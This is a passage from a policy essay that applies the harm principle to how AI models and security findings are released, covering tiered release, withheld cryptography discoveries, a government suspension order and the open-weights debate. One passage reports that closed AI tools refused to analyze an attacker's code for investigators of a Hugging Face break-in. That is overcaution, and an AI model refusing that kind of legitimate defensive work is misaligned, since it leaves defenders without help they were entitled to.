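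Özcan and colleagues try to restore some middle options by proposing tiers of release, in which a model's openness depends on its assessed risk and demonstrated safety. For example, a developer might publish the weights of a smaller model that hospitals can run themselves, while offering its most capable model only through accounts. This works only if the dangerous ability is missing from the published weights, not just hidden behind a safeguard that users can remove. Amodei mentions modular training research by Anthropic and AE Studio as one promising way to make open models safer.

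A legislature could combine tiers with a safe harbor, a rule that protects developers from liability for later misuse if they carry out specified tests and precautions. Small developers would know what they had to do and wouldn't need to fear lawsuits over strangers' crimes. But once a developer had passed the required tests, it would have less reason to look for dangers the tests missed, so officials would have to keep updating the rule.

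### Two decisions about cryptography

Within one week, Anthropic published one set of discoveries about encryption and announced that it was withholding another. The published papers, released on November 30, 2026, concern lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist future quantum computers. One describes a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two US standards. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the attack is far slower against the versions in use than attacks researchers already knew, and even those are far too slow to matter. A panel of 21 cryptographers calculated that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations.

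Anthropic had given drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. Publication then let everyone else check the work. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) welcomed such research and urged standards bodies to approve more systems based on different designs. It also predicted that somebody would soon improve the attack, so publishing carried some risk. But the people who may have to replace a weak system need to know what makes it weak, and criminals cannot use the attack in the meantime.

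On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not disclose their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries (Anthropic, 2026). They had already told the government, which on December 2 called for a faster move to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

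They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Even so, publishing a method could help attackers before defenders had replaced the vulnerable systems, and the companies themselves need months to replace theirs. In Scanlon's terms, they gave people a reason to change their encryption but withheld the means of breaking it. Volokh doubted that governments would often vouch for a warning whose details stayed secret, but this time the government had its own reason to, since it wanted people to switch.

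The case for secrecy weakens with time. The companies acknowledge, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Until adversaries make them, the few people who know the methods have a power no one else has. Once most systems have moved to the new standards, secrecy will protect hardly anyone, and researchers will have a strong claim to see the work.

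### When the government does the withholding

The harm principle limits coercion, so a company that freely keeps its own discovery secret doesn't have to satisfy it, any more than a chemist who chooses not to stock arsenic. If a court had ordered Anthropic to suppress the lattice papers, the state would have needed to show that suppression would prevent harm, which would have been difficult because the attack is so impractical. The December decision is less clearly voluntary, because the companies consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, and a company may find it hard to ignore advice from officials who can shut down its product.

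That June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government feared that a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) would give unapproved users Fable's hacking abilities. One official wanted the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Anthropic later announced in *Claude Fable 5.2* that it had restored access to Fable 5.

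The White House separately refused to let Anthropic offer Mythos to more companies through Project Glasswing, its program for selected defenders. Anthropic complied, though Mowshowitz doubts that the White House had clear legal authority. He cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson's warning that informal decisions like this favor well-connected companies and can be worse than formal regulation.

The harm principle can allow the June order if it was, as the official described, a delay while defenders prepared. But the order wasn't based on formal testing or an agreed threshold, and customers had already started using the models. The administration was also in a long-running dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to hurt the company. Transformer accepts that the government may need the power to block dangerous models but calls this arrangement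 "the worst version" of a licensing system. Mill thought the preventive function of government was especially easy to abuse. If officials had published their criteria beforehand, people could at least have checked whether officials followed them.

### The argument of July 2026

The next dispute was about open models. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers.

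Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies responded with a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). They conceded that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent teams can find and repair flaws in an open model. They also thought that relying on a few closed models would weaken competition and let a handful of failures disrupt important technology. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

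OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, but Anthropic did not. Amodei replied that his company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not reduce misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). He doubted the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

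Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt (2026), thought these proposals would conveniently protect Anthropic from competition. He argued that if tests can catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper rivals. He agreed that safety testing is important but warned that a legal requirement can become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can manage. In his view, vetting technologies in advance has usually worked badly.

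His point about distillation is persuasive for misuse by criminals. But Amodei's main reason was his fear that an authoritarian government would use the resulting models for military power and repression, whether or not anyone published the weights. That fear may justify the crackdown, but not as a restriction on publishing. Masnick's worry about the cost of testing applies more directly. Exempting less capable models answers much of it, and some of the industry proposals that Amodei welcomed would do this.

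In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, who strongly favors open weights, proposed that a government should need clear evidence of two things before blocking a release. The first is that the release would make catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage and not ordinary fraud, much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools. The second is that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger, and not just send people to another country or website for the same thing. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model had crossed that threshold, but he thought one eventually would.

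Buytaert's two conditions fit the broad version of the harm principle well, since they require a grave harm and a restriction that would prevent some of it. His demand for clear evidence is stricter than Feinberg's rules, which require a lower probability the worse the possible harm is. That demand would be much too strict if it meant waiting for an attack, but a government can often get good evidence of what a model can do by testing it before release. So Buytaert's conditions would work best alongside the mandatory testing that Amodei wants.

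The test also leaves out the value of the release. A model might make it much easier both to start an epidemic and to design a vaccine, and Feinberg would have a legislature weigh both effects. Passing Buytaert's test should therefore allow a government to consider blocking a release, but not require it to block one.

### Why not punish the misusers instead?

The locksmith can object that the police should catch burglars instead. Punishing a burglar takes nothing away from hobbyists and falls on the person who chose the crime. Mill reasoned similarly when he preferred restraining violent drunks to limiting the number of beer houses.

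For burglary, this is nearly a complete answer. The police catch some burglars, the threat of prison deters others, and an insurer can pay for the stolen jewelry. It's a much weaker answer when the crime could kill thousands of people and the criminal doesn't fear arrest. Punishment can't compensate the people killed. Someone who releases a virus may expect to die of it, and a hacker may work for a foreign government that will protect him. If the attacker runs an open model on his own computer, the developer has no record of what he asked.

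Punishment and milder restrictions also work well together. Like Mill's register, a hosted model's records make misusers easier to catch, which makes the threat of punishment more credible.

### Who controls access, and who goes without?

Every restriction short of a ban gives somebody the power to decide who may use the capability. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but thinks restricting access may favor large AI companies without keeping advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

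Restrictions have already hurt defenders. When investigators examined a break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, closed American tools refused to analyze the attacker's code. The investigators instead used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to review more than 17,000 actions, The Next Web reports. The attacker had already broken in, so the refusals hindered the investigators without stopping him.

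In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz replies that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first. If everyone gets the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish their repairs. So open release can at most put the two sides on equal terms. He adds that attackers used to be short of talent because most skilled people don't want to be criminals, but that AI now makes up for the shortage.

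This is a good reason to give defenders early access, but such access helps only those who receive it. Quick approval for Defense Access might have spared Hugging Face's investigators the refusals. Anthropic has also offered $35 million in credits to organizations securing open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. But approved defenders still depend on a company that can withdraw access at its sole discretion. The June order showed that a government can also cut off defenders overnight, along with everyone else.

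A company or government that alone controls a powerful hacking tool could use it to harm others, and the harm principle can take this danger into account. A state that restricts publication should therefore also limit the power of the people who control access. It could require them to publish their criteria for granting access, and let rejected applicants appeal to somebody outside the company.

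### What if a foreign developer releases it anyway?

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after Fable 5 went offline, and cited the American order as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 percent. Masnick thinks restrictions on open models would have a similar effect on a larger scale, leading programmers around the world to build on foreign models.

If misusers can already download an equivalent model from abroad, a domestic ban fails the second part of Buytaert's test. This objection is weaker when no foreign developer has yet reached that capability, because a restriction can then allow time for repairs that will still protect people when a foreign model appears. But a ban that works only by keeping a capability scarce stops protecting people as soon as somebody else publishes it.

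Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even China's government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on preventing biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Without such an agreement, a government whose foreign rivals are only a few months behind has a much better case for a short delay that defenders will use than for a permanent ban.
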